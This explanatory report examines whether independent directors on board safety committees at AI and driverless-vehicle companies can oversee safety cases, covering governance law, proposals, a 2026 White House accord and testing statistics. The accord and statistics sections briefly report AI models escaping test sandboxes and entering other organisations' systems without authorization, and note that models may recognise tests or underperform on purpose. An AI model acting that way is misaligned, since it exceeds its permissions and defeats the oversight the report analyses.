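# Board Safety Committees at AI and Autonomous Vehicle Companies, and Whether Independent Directors Can Oversee a Safety Case They Cannot Verify

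## Boards, independent directors and safety cases

Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) or driverless vehicles largely decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to deploy, which means releasing a model or running vehicles with no human driver. They increasingly explain this deployment decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. One proposed check on the decision is a board safety committee, a group of directors whom the board has assigned to oversee safety. In September 2026, six AI companies promised independent committees of this kind in a voluntary White House accord. The main objection to these committees is that part-time outside directors cannot oversee a safety case they are unable to verify.

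### What a board does

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board of directors. Large companies use the second arrangement. The board typically appoints the chief executive and other senior officers, sets the broad direction and approves the biggest decisions, while the officers and their staff run the company from day to day. The engineers who train a model or write driving software report up a chain that ends with the chief executive. The board is above that chain but not part of it, and most directors have other jobs.

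Stockholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. The directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Roughly, loyalty means putting the company's interests before their own, and care means informing themselves before they decide.

Some directors are also managers, the chief executive most often. An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no material financial tie to the company beyond a director's pay and permitted shares. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has detailed tests for this. Under the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026), most listed companies need a majority of independent directors, and nobody counts as independent until the board has determined that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Several ties rule a director out automatically.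 They include:

- having worked for the company within the last three years, or having a close relative who was an executive officer there in that time;
- having received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, apart from fees for board service and some deferred pay for past work;
- working now for another business whose payments to or from the company, in any of the last three fiscal years, came to more than $1 million or 2 percent of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

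Even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director from counting as independent. The exchange says its concern is independence from management, and a large shareholder can be very independent of management.

In *Independence and Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman sets a different standard for people who review the safety of driverless cars. He considers a review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer. One of his examples of such an incentive is an assessor whose stock options, worth a few million dollars, become worthless if a "no" makes the company miss its date. A director could pass every NYSE test and still fail both parts of Koopman's definition by holding many shares and knowing nothing about machine learning. Privately held companies aren't subject to the exchange's rules, so it is worth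 asking what test they use when they call a director independent.

### Committees, advisory boards and review boards

A full board has too much to do to follow every subject closely, so it delegates. In a Delaware corporation formed since mid-1996, the board can set up a committee of one or more directors and give it almost all of the board's powers. The exceptions are changes to the bylaws and most matters on which stockholders must vote. Unless the company has chosen other rules, a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. A committee of four can therefore act with three members present and two votes in favor.

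A board can ask a safety committee only to review and recommend, or it can delegate its power over releases so that the committee can stop one. The NYSE requires listed companies, with some exceptions, to have audit, pay and nominating committees, and it sets detailed rules for their membership. An audit committee, for example, needs at least three members, all independent and financially literate, one of whom must have accounting or financial expertise. The NYSE manual has no equivalent rules for safety committees, so a company that wants one has to decide for itself who should sit on it and what they should know.

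According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's Safety and Security Committee would consist of a machine-learning professor, a technology chief executive, a retired general and a former general counsel. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board would share the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) described this power slightly more strongly, as the authority to halt a release that the committee finds unsafe.

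A safety advisory board is easy to confuse with a board safety committee, partly because of its name. It is a panel of outside experts with no vote, no legal duty of oversight and no power to stop a release. Uber formed one after one of its test vehicles struck and killed a pedestrian in March 2018. *Uber Establishes Oversight Board for Self-driving Development* (Posky, 2019) reported that the board's six members had direct access to executives but no official authority in the company. The driverless-trucking company Gatik has a similar council of former transport officials and industry executives. Koopman suggests that journalists who hear that an advisory board ensures safety ask whether it has an absolute veto over a release.

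An internal review board, by contrast, can have plenty of power, but its members are managers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a Waymo Safety Board of executives from the company's safety, engineering and product teams. Motional, a robotaxi company that Hyundai backs, has a Safety Review Board of company leaders. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), the board approves safety cases, decides how much remaining risk to accept and decides whether software releases and deployments go ahead. The members of these boards know their systems well, but they work for the companies that want to launch them.

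A board safety committee is supposed to be independent of management and have real power over the decision. But its members mostly lack the managers' knowledge, which becomes a problem when they review a safety case.

### A safety case for a driverless taxi

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, takes its definition of a safety case from an older defence standard. Under that definition, reproduced in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a specified use in a specified environment. The environment matters because a driverless taxi may be safe only on certain streets, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Engineers call this set of conditions its operational design domain.

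Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city district, in daylight and dry weather, on streets with a limit of 30 miles an hour. The company is invented, but the outline of its safety case follows Motional's. The top claim is that, within those conditions, the taxi poses no unreasonable risk to its passengers or to anyone else on the road. Three sub-claims support it:

- **The company runs the fleet responsibly.** The evidence is inspection records for the cars, training records for the staff who assist them remotely, and a log of how managers dealt with each safety concern that employees raised.
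- **The taxi stays safe when a part fails.** The evidence is an analysis of how each component could fail, plus closed-course tests in which engineers disable a sensor or a steering motor and watch whether the car brings itself to a safe stop.
- **The taxi drives at least as well as a competent human.** The evidence is results from simulation, from the closed course and from supervised driving in the district itself.

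All three have to hold. A taxi that drives well is unsafe if its steering motor fails, and even a sturdy one is unsafe if its operator skips inspections. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out a standard notation for this reasoning, called claims, arguments and evidence. The writer breaks a large claim into the smaller claims that make it up, until each can rest directly on evidence. The arguments are the inferences that connect the claims to each other and to the evidence.

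A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or an inference. Koopman and Widen describe a real robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus, a long bus with a pivot in the middle, because the robotaxi's tracking system followed the front half of the bus and ignored the back half. Imagine that an engineer at the invented company reads about this crash and finds that the company's simulator contains only rigid buses, although a route with articulated buses runs through the district.

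The simulation results are still accurate, but they no longer show that the taxi can drive competently on these streets. This is an undercutting defeater, which breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim. If the engineer had found that the simulator failed to record some collisions, that would be an undermining defeater, because the evidence itself would be faulty. A taxi hitting a bus in the district would be a rebutting defeater, because it would count directly against the claim. To address the problem with the rigid buses, the company could run new tests with articulated ones, keep its taxis off the route, or try to argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

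A safety case also keeps changing. Motional reviews its safety case when it changes the software, the hardware or the scope of a deployment, or when monitoring and investigations produce new findings. Within a few months, directors might be relying on a case quite different from the one they approved.

A safety case for an AI model cannot rely on a short list of streets and weather conditions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes one whose top claim is that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the model is incapable of causing one, that safeguards would prevent it, that the model could do great harm but reliably behaves as intended, or, for much more powerful systems, that the model is safe according to credible AI advisers.

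### The argument against oversight

An outside director who reads the taxi company's safety case will see an accurate statement that the simulation results are good. Unless somebody tells her, she will not learn that the simulations included only rigid buses and no articulated ones.

Whether this defeats her purpose depends on what her job is. Verification means checking for oneself that the evidence is sound and that it supports the claim. Oversight means seeing to it that somebody has properly checked the claim, that problems reach the board and that people act on them. "Directors cannot oversee what they cannot verify" runs the two together. A more careful version of the objection, which has relatives in the debate over company accounts that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, goes like this:

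1. Outside directors cannot check the evidence in a safety case themselves.
2. To oversee the safety case, they need grounds for trusting it that do not come from the management that wrote it.
3. What they know about the company comes from management.
4. Management chooses, pays and informs the consultants they could turn to.
5. So outside directors have no such grounds, and cannot oversee the safety case.

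The claim that directors cannot check the evidence rests on limits of time and access as well as skill. To find the rigid buses in the simulator, a director would have to think of the question, get access to the simulator and understand what she saw. She would also have to go through the steering tests and the inspection records. Technical training helps with some of this, but only if it is in the relevant field. Koopman warns that technical experts can tell a story in which a reviewer without the right expertise finds no fault. His example is a review board whose members are strong on operational safety but have only a shallow knowledge of machine learning.

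It can sometimes be reasonable to rely on something one cannot check. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of understanding part of a safety case. A decision-maker with direct grasp can reconstruct and defend that part herself. One with warranted deference cannot, but she knows what role it plays in the case and has defensible grounds for trusting the people who produced it. Barrett and colleagues accept warranted deference as long as the decision-maker makes it visible and justifies it. They do not require her grounds to come from outside management, and the grounds can include analysis that the developers supply.

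The argument against board committees rests on incentives. Koopman imagines a head of engineering whose large bonus depends on an on-time launch, and a chief executive whom the board will fire if a delay makes the company miss its next round of funding. If a director trusts the simulation results only because these two people told her they were good, she seems to have very little reason for that trust.

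Outside directors know less about a system than management does. They mostly try to close this information gap with papers and presentations from the company's officers, and they have little else to go on. OpenAI described a similar arrangement for its committee, whose members were to receive briefings from company leadership and have regular contact with the safety and security teams, who are also employees.

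An outside firm or institute can examine the company's safety case or safety controls, but it may depend on management as well. Koopman's extreme example is an assessor who knows that refusing to sign off will mean being replaced by someone more willing. A milder problem is that a consultant who helps a company prepare for an assessment can no longer assess it independently. Even a careful assessor under no pressure has to work with what the company provides. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme by reviewing the company's policy documents and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the programme met the relevant industry standards. That finding concerns how Waymo builds and manages its safety case, and the audit did not directly test whether a car will detect the back half of a bus.

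The law does not require directors to find their own advisers. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation". That wording leaves room for management to select the expert.

The argument therefore works by elimination. A director might base her trust on her own checking, on what she knows about the company or on outside experts, and the premises rule these out one at a time. To reject the conclusion, someone would have to show that a premise is false or find a fourth basis for trust.

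## Proposed and existing safety committees at AI and vehicle companies

A board committee would have a better chance against this argument if it could choose its own experts, hear from people who do not report to the chief executive, and delay a release until it was satisfied. Legal scholars have proposed similar committees, six AI companies have promised them, and some AI and vehicle companies already have a body that does some of this work. Few of these committees and panels clearly have even one of those powers.

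### A committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states amend their corporate law to require AI startups to set up a board committee on AI safety. They developed the proposal after studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had all adopted unusual legal structures, hoping to combine a public mission with the need to make money. At OpenAI, for example, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit business.

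Fan and Nguyen's main evidence that such structures don't work is that safety staff kept leaving OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left in 2020 over safety concerns and founded Anthropic with other former employees. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, six months after OpenAI fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their team's job was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to Fan and Nguyen, the experts who quit that month believed the company had repeatedly failed to address their concerns.

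These resignations are fairly weak evidence about the legal structure. Safety researchers might leave a company with an excellent board committee if the committee listened to them and disagreed. But the resignations suggest that employees who saw risks could not find anyone who would act on them. A committee of directors could fill that gap if staff could reach it without going through their managers.

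Fan and Nguyen would give the committee three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in the private sector. To help startups find candidates, they suggest posting a list of willing researchers on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for startup investors. The members would keep up with the risks and benefits of AI with help from experts inside and outside the company. They would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits, and create a "vertical and horizontal" oversight structure to hold managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen do not describe that structure further.

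Fan and Nguyen model the AI safety committee on the audit committee of a listed company. As they describe it, an audit committee approves the auditor's work in advance and runs a procedure for handling complaints about the accounts. They want the safety committee to have similar responsibilities for safety audits, but their list of its duties includes neither of these powers. With equivalent powers, the committee could decide who examined a safety case, and an engineer who noticed a gap in the tests could report it straight to the directors. Outside directors would then have experts and information that did not come to them through management.

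They also give their committee no power to stop a release. It makes recommendations to the full board, so a startup could comply with the law and still release a model that all three members thought unsafe. Investors in a venture-backed startup usually have seats on the board and often hold most of the votes, so three safety experts could easily lose an argument about a release date.

Fan and Nguyen present the committee as an extension of rules that listed companies already follow, but the federal regulation they cite is mostly about disclosure. Under it, a company must state whether it has audit, pay and nominating committees and which of their members are not independent. The duty to have these committees comes largely from the stock exchanges, whose rules don't cover private companies. A state law would cover them, but companies can choose where to incorporate, so a state that acted alone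 might lose its AI startups to another. Fan and Nguyen accept that their rule would also cost startups money they need for building models, but they think the danger from AI is serious enough to justify the expense.

### A committee for the company's main risks

Boards can create safety committees without legislation. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) advises boards to create a committee specific to their company's industry, with first responsibility for legal compliance and for protecting people the company's main business might harm. Strine is a former chief justice of Delaware who also led its business court, so his advice carries some weight with boards and their lawyers.

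He thinks boards give too much work to their audit committees. Financial compliance is hard enough on its own, and audit committees prioritize financial expertise even though the greatest danger a company poses may have nothing to do with its accounts. If a separate committee oversees the main business risks, the board can appoint people who understand them. A robotaxi company might choose a retired rail safety engineer over another former finance chief.

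Strine also thinks directors should learn about technology they did not build by seeing how it is used. At a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, for example, directors should see the system at work from both the loan officer's side and the customer's, and find out which human and automatic checks surround it. He expects this to clear up much of the complexity and help generalists ask good questions. He also wants directors to insist on patient answers free of jargon, and to ask themselves honestly whether some of them should be replaced by people with more relevant skills.

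A director of the taxi company who took this advice might ride in the taxis, sit with the staff who assist them remotely and watch the simulator run. She would understand the safety case better, and she might think to ask what kinds of vehicle the simulator contains. But management would arrange the visit, and a smooth ride through the district would not show her how the taxis handle articulated buses. She would still have no independent reason to believe the answers to her questions.

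Strine's advice about employees may be more useful here. He wants boards to make clear that staff can raise concerns in good faith, since they know a lot about how a technology affects customers. He also suggests turning pay committees into workforce committees that listen to employees on a wide range of subjects. An engineer who has found a gap in the simulations works for the company too, but she may not have a large bonus that depends on the launch date. If she can speak to a director, the director gets information that management did not select.

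Strine still thinks regulation is necessary. He would start with strict liability for companies whose AI harms people, so that they pay even if nobody can prove they were careless. Later the law might allow a defense for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safe. Strict liability would also help a safety committee. If the company has to pay for every crash its taxis cause, a director can argue for a delay partly on grounds of profit.

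### Whether any committee could be enough

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, argues that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risks from AI and that governments will have to regulate them. Board Agenda summarized his argument in December 2023, shortly after the crisis at OpenAI. He says that if an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He also expects any creative governance structure to struggle to contain the profit motive, a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". He thinks nobody has yet designed a company that can prevent it, but he concedes that good governance can help until governments step in.

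Timing matters much more for some AI models than for vehicles. If a company's robotaxis start hitting buses, it can take them off the road the same day, which limits the number of crashes, however terrible they may be. With a model that could do irreversible harm, a committee would have to act before the release, or even before a training run if the model might be dangerous inside the company. Reviewing only past events would do little to prevent the risk Tallarita has in mind.

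Tallarita also wants boards to have what he calls cognitive distance, a difference between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. The OpenAI board that fired Altman contained many AI experts, and he thinks it may have had too little of this distance to decide well. The more business-minded board that replaced it may have had the same shortage. The same concern applies to Fan and Nguyen's proposed committee, which would consist entirely of AI safety experts. Three researchers from the same few laboratories might miss flaws in a set of tests that an outsider would notice immediately. But an outsider might not understand the engineers' reply, so a committee probably needs both experts and outsiders.

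Tallarita also thinks it is not enough for directors to be independent of executives and investors. A director with no ties to anyone has no reason to favor safety over an early launch, and the stockholders who elect her may want the launch. He suggests that directors need encouragement to pursue the social goal, perhaps through outside scrutiny of their decisions or specially designed incentives. Outside scrutiny would require the company to publish at least part of what its committee decided and why.

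### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported, each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, around areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into computer systems;
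- an internal team that makes sure the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, oversees them, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

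The passage about breaking into computer systems followed several incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

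A director on one of these committees would hear from the teams that run the controls, so she would not depend entirely on a summary by those teams' executives. Her only source from outside the company would be the external auditor's report, so it matters a lot who hires the auditor, which the accord does not specify.

An analysis in the National Law Review identifies further gaps. The accord does not specify what the auditor must test or require anyone to publish the results. It lets each company decide how the committee operates and what it must do when the auditor finds a serious problem. No agency supervises the companies, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called the document "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he characterized the approach as corporate "self-policing".

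The accord covers only whether a company's controls operate as intended, and a safety case can fail even when they all do. At the invented taxi company, the inspection log might be complete and the hazard-reporting system might work perfectly, but the simulator would still contain no articulated buses. An auditor asked to check the controls could give the company a clean report.

None of the four layers covers the decision to release a model, either. The committee's duty to make sure the company fixes problems might imply a power to delay a release until they are fixed, but a chief executive in a hurry could equally read it as a duty to follow up afterwards. A board can avoid this dispute by delegating its power over releases to the committee from the start.

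Some of these gaps may close over time. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, although Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The signatories also accepted that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. Illinois has passed legislation on safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

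The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on December 3, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House listed SpaceX, rather than xAI, among the companies present. By December 31, 2026, according to Reuters, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

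A company that starts without a safety committee will probably hire its auditor before the committee first meets, leaving management or the full board to choose who will advise the committee. The committee could ask for a different auditor later, but new directors may be reluctant to do so at their first meeting.

The January meeting also has a modest purpose, which is to review compliance with the accord. A committee could do that by confirming that the team, the auditor and the controls exist, without ever discussing whether a particular model is safe to release. That may be reasonable for a first meeting, but it would become a problem if the committees kept treating compliance as their whole job.

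### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI had a safety committee of directors well before it signed the accord. The board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike resigned, with Altman as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and the company made it an independent committee of four directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

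OpenAI's safety committee shares the authority to delay a release with the full board, so it is somewhat unclear what happens when the two disagree. If the committee can act alone, two or three outside directors can stop the release of OpenAI's most valuable product. If it needs the full board's agreement, it has roughly as much influence as any group of directors with a strong opinion. Press reports in 2025 that the committee could halt an unsafe release suggest that it can act alone.

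In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee one of the conditions for allowing OpenAI to reorganize its for-profit business. Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business, and Kolter attends the for-profit's board meetings as an observer, not a director. Unlike a company that has only promised to have a committee, OpenAI could not abolish its committee quietly, because it would have to explain itself to both attorneys general.

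Kolter can follow a technical argument about a model's evaluations, and the committee's other three members can rely on him for questions they can't judge themselves. He does not work under the chief executive, but he still relies largely on what the company's leaders and safety teams show him, so if they all missed something, he would have to notice it himself.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. The trust is separate from the board, so it is not a board safety committee, but it gives some directors a reason to worry less about what investors think of them.

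*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the company would handle dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, the board approved the document and any changes to it after consulting the trust, and received reports on the models' capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, had to tell the board and the trust about any decision to go ahead with a deployment before acting on it.

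The directors therefore had a chance to object before a model was released, and because officers work under the board's direction, a majority of directors could have stopped the release. But releases did not require the board's approval, so a worried director would have had to persuade her colleagues to overrule a decision the chief executive had already made.

The study gave Anthropic 25 percent on the criterion of having a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, because its board played a role but had no designated risk committee. This criterion counted for half of the oversight mark, and Anthropic scored 50 percent on oversight overall, so it must have averaged about 75 percent on the other half. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, so the score describes an earlier arrangement. Under the accord, the company has now promised an independent committee.

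The same policy provided for an outside review about once a year. The reviewer would assess whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. That would not show that a model was safe, because a company could follow every procedure and still draw the wrong conclusion from its tests.

Anthropic has since planned for outsiders to have much closer access. RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a partnership in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. They could see how a company trains its models and decides to deploy them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is also discussing pilot programs with nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do.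 The developer remains responsible for a model's safety.

Evaluators of this kind could check safety evidence that directors cannot check themselves. An evaluator with an employee's access to the taxi company's simulator could look through its list of vehicles in a morning. Whether this helped a board committee would depend on whether the evaluators could report to it directly and were willing to embarrass the company that let them in. RTTNews reports that the field has no established standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Anthropic has indicated that funding might eventually come from pooled industry money or a government-backed scheme.

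### Companies with a controlling owner

A safety committee can have every formal power and still be weak if one person can replace its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes that give him a majority, so directors keep their seats only as long as he wants them to. An independent committee at Meta could vote to delay a model and have its members replaced soon afterwards. The accord does not protect against this.

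Nvidia is also a listed company and Google belongs to one, so both already have experience with independent audit committees. xAI is different. Fan and Nguyen devote part of their study of the company to Elon Musk's conflicts of interest, and Musk himself signed the accord for xAI. A committee there would need directors willing to refuse him. Exchange-style tests of employment and payments cannot identify such people in advance, and neither can the word "independent" in the accord.

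### Advisers and managers at vehicle companies

Vehicle companies have tended to appoint outside advisers. Uber's Self-Driving Safety and Responsibility Board originated in an external review that the company commissioned after its fatal crash in March 2018. Posky reported in October 2019 that the review had recommended the board, with support from the federal road safety regulator, and that Uber had only recently chosen the members, about a year and a half after the crash.

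Argo AI, a driverless-car company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, formed an independent panel in August 2022. *Argo AI Moves to Reassure Public on Driverless Tech* (Hope, 2022) reported that the company hoped to improve public perception of autonomous vehicles and be more transparent. A Pew survey had found that 44 percent of adults thought widespread use of driverless cars would be a bad idea for society. Argo shut down that October, before the panel could do much.

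A panel meant partly to reassure may still give good advice. Former regulators and crash investigators might well ask about articulated buses, and an executive who respects them might order new tests. If the executive doesn't, an adviser can complain or resign. A public resignation could hurt a company that recruited her for her reputation, but it is a crude form of pressure, and she can use it only once. A director who loses the same argument remains on the board with a legal duty to keep watching the problem.

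The bodies with authority over safety at these companies are made up of managers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes the process at Waymo in 2020. Before the company used a new version of its driving system or expanded significantly into new conditions, staff had to determine whether the system was ready for that use and vehicle. The move from test drivers to fully driverless operation was examined most closely. Issues that needed senior management's attention went to the Waymo Safety Board, which was made up of executives.

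A procedure like this would suit a committee of directors because it produces a definite decision at a definite time, and the largest decisions, such as the first driverless rides in a new city, are rare enough for part-time directors to handle. The company could require the committee's consent for those and leave routine software updates to its executives. However, an important change might look routine, and if managers decide which issues reach the directors, the directors will not see the problems that managers misjudge.

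A committee with its own budget could send someone to look for such problems without asking management first. Neither Fan and Nguyen nor the accord provides for that, although both rely on outside audits.

| Body | Legal status | Power to stop a release | Own budget | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen's AI safety committee (proposal) | Board committee under state law | None listed | None listed | In-house and outside experts, periodic audits |
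| Strine's industry committee (proposal) | Voluntary board committee | Left to each board | Left to each board | Management, demonstrations, employees |
| White House accord committees (promised) | Board committees under a voluntary agreement | Unclear; must see that the company fixes problems | None in the accord | Teams running the controls, internal checkers, external auditor |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board committee, part of terms with two attorneys general | Can delay a release; shares this authority with the full board | Not stated | Company leaders, safety and security teams |
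| Anthropic's board under its 2025 policy | Full board, with no risk committee | Only by overruling the officers | Not stated | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Uber's safety board (2019) | Outside advisers | None | Not stated | Direct access to executives |
| Motional's Safety Review Board | Committee of managers | Yes | Not stated | The company's own staff and safety case |

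## What directors can and cannot check in a safety case

Whatever powers a company gives its safety committee, the members still have to decide whether to believe the safety case in front of them. The argument against board committees starts from the premise that outside directors cannot check the evidence themselves. This is mostly true, but a reviewer can check more than the evidence:

- **The evidence.** Are the test results accurate? The most direct check is to rerun a test.
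- **The inference.** Do the results support the claim that rests on them?
- **The process.** Who ran the tests, what access did they have, and who disagreed with the conclusion?
- **The people.** Are the authors and approvers of the case competent, and what do they gain from a release?

A lay director (one with no training in the relevant engineering) can check very little of the evidence in a safety case. She can check more of the inference drawn from that evidence than one might expect, and quite a lot about the process and people behind the case.

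### Rerunning the tests

A lay director cannot run a driving simulator or measure how well a model hacks into computers. She can choose a test and ask someone competent to repeat it while she watches, which might expose careless or fabricated results. But repeating the test would not reveal that the hypothetical taxi company's simulator lacks articulated buses, because the same simulations would produce the same good results.

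Outsiders can sometimes check evidence without the company's help. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, did this for driverless cars in July 2026. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and estimated that only 22 percent were serious enough to report to the police. They then compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same areas. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall but 4 percent higher in Austin.

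A director can read a study like this without any engineering knowledge, and its researchers do not work for the company. But the driverless miles date from 2021 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about this month's software. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. The institute's president, David Harkey, also warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). A company that has not yet launched has no such record to study.

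### How much a clean record proves

Safety cases often rely on nothing bad having happened during testing. How reassuring this is depends on the amount of testing, and a director can calculate it with one division.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5 percent.

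About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless service is no deadlier than that, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Human drivers would on average cause three deaths over that distance, so a service exactly as safe as they are would have only a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, only slightly more than the minimum. A single death would raise the minimum to about 395 million miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the three months to June, so at that pace it would need another seven or eight months to reach 395 million. According to Clubic, Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes because it does not yet have enough miles to report them separately. Its record is much stronger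 on this broader measure. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58.

Even the combined mileage is limited as evidence, because it comes from city streets, while the national death rate includes highways. It also spans several years of software changes, so the older miles are evidence that today's version is safe only if the updates made nothing worse. The evidence for any single city is much thinner. According to Waymo, its cars covered more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, over which a typical driver would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. A typical driver would have about a 30 percent chance of driving that far without one, so even a perfect record there would prove little about the cars' risk of such serious crashes. Waymo's Atlanta figures are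 statistically significant for more common events, such as crashes in which an airbag opens.

If the invented taxi company ran 50 taxis for 100 miles a day each, it would need about 137 years to cover 250 million miles. Its directors will therefore have to decide without direct evidence about deaths. They will rely on simulations, closed-course tests and less serious crashes, and on the inferences that connect these to the risk of killing someone.

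The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. If a model gets through 1,000 test runs without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent. The true rate might be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular model can reach a million uses very quickly. Smaller tests can easily miss real problems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5 percent of test runs. At that rate, a company doing only 100 runs would have a 22 percent chance of seeing no attempts.

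The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If engineers tested 50 scenarios 20 times each, they would have 1,000 runs, but in the worst case they would learn little more than they could from 50 runs, for which the bound is 6 percent. Asking how many different situations the engineers tested is therefore more useful than asking how many tests they ran, and a director can ask it without knowing anything about machine learning.

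Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Clymer and colleagues note that users may collectively put far more effort than the testers did into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and that inputs too rare to appear in testing may still appear among millions of users. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, in which case more runs of the same kind would not help. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI before he quit, argues that current tests cannot guarantee that models will behave safely after deployment.

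### Whether the results support the claim

A lay director can start by checking how the safety case defines "safe". Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 requires whoever writes the safety case to define the term. A company might define it as crashing less often than human drivers, which Koopman and Widen consider insufficient. By about 2023, San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. No one definitively showed that any of these incidents had hurt anyone, but a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine to avoid a crash can endanger other people. Most such incidents would not appear in a crash rate.

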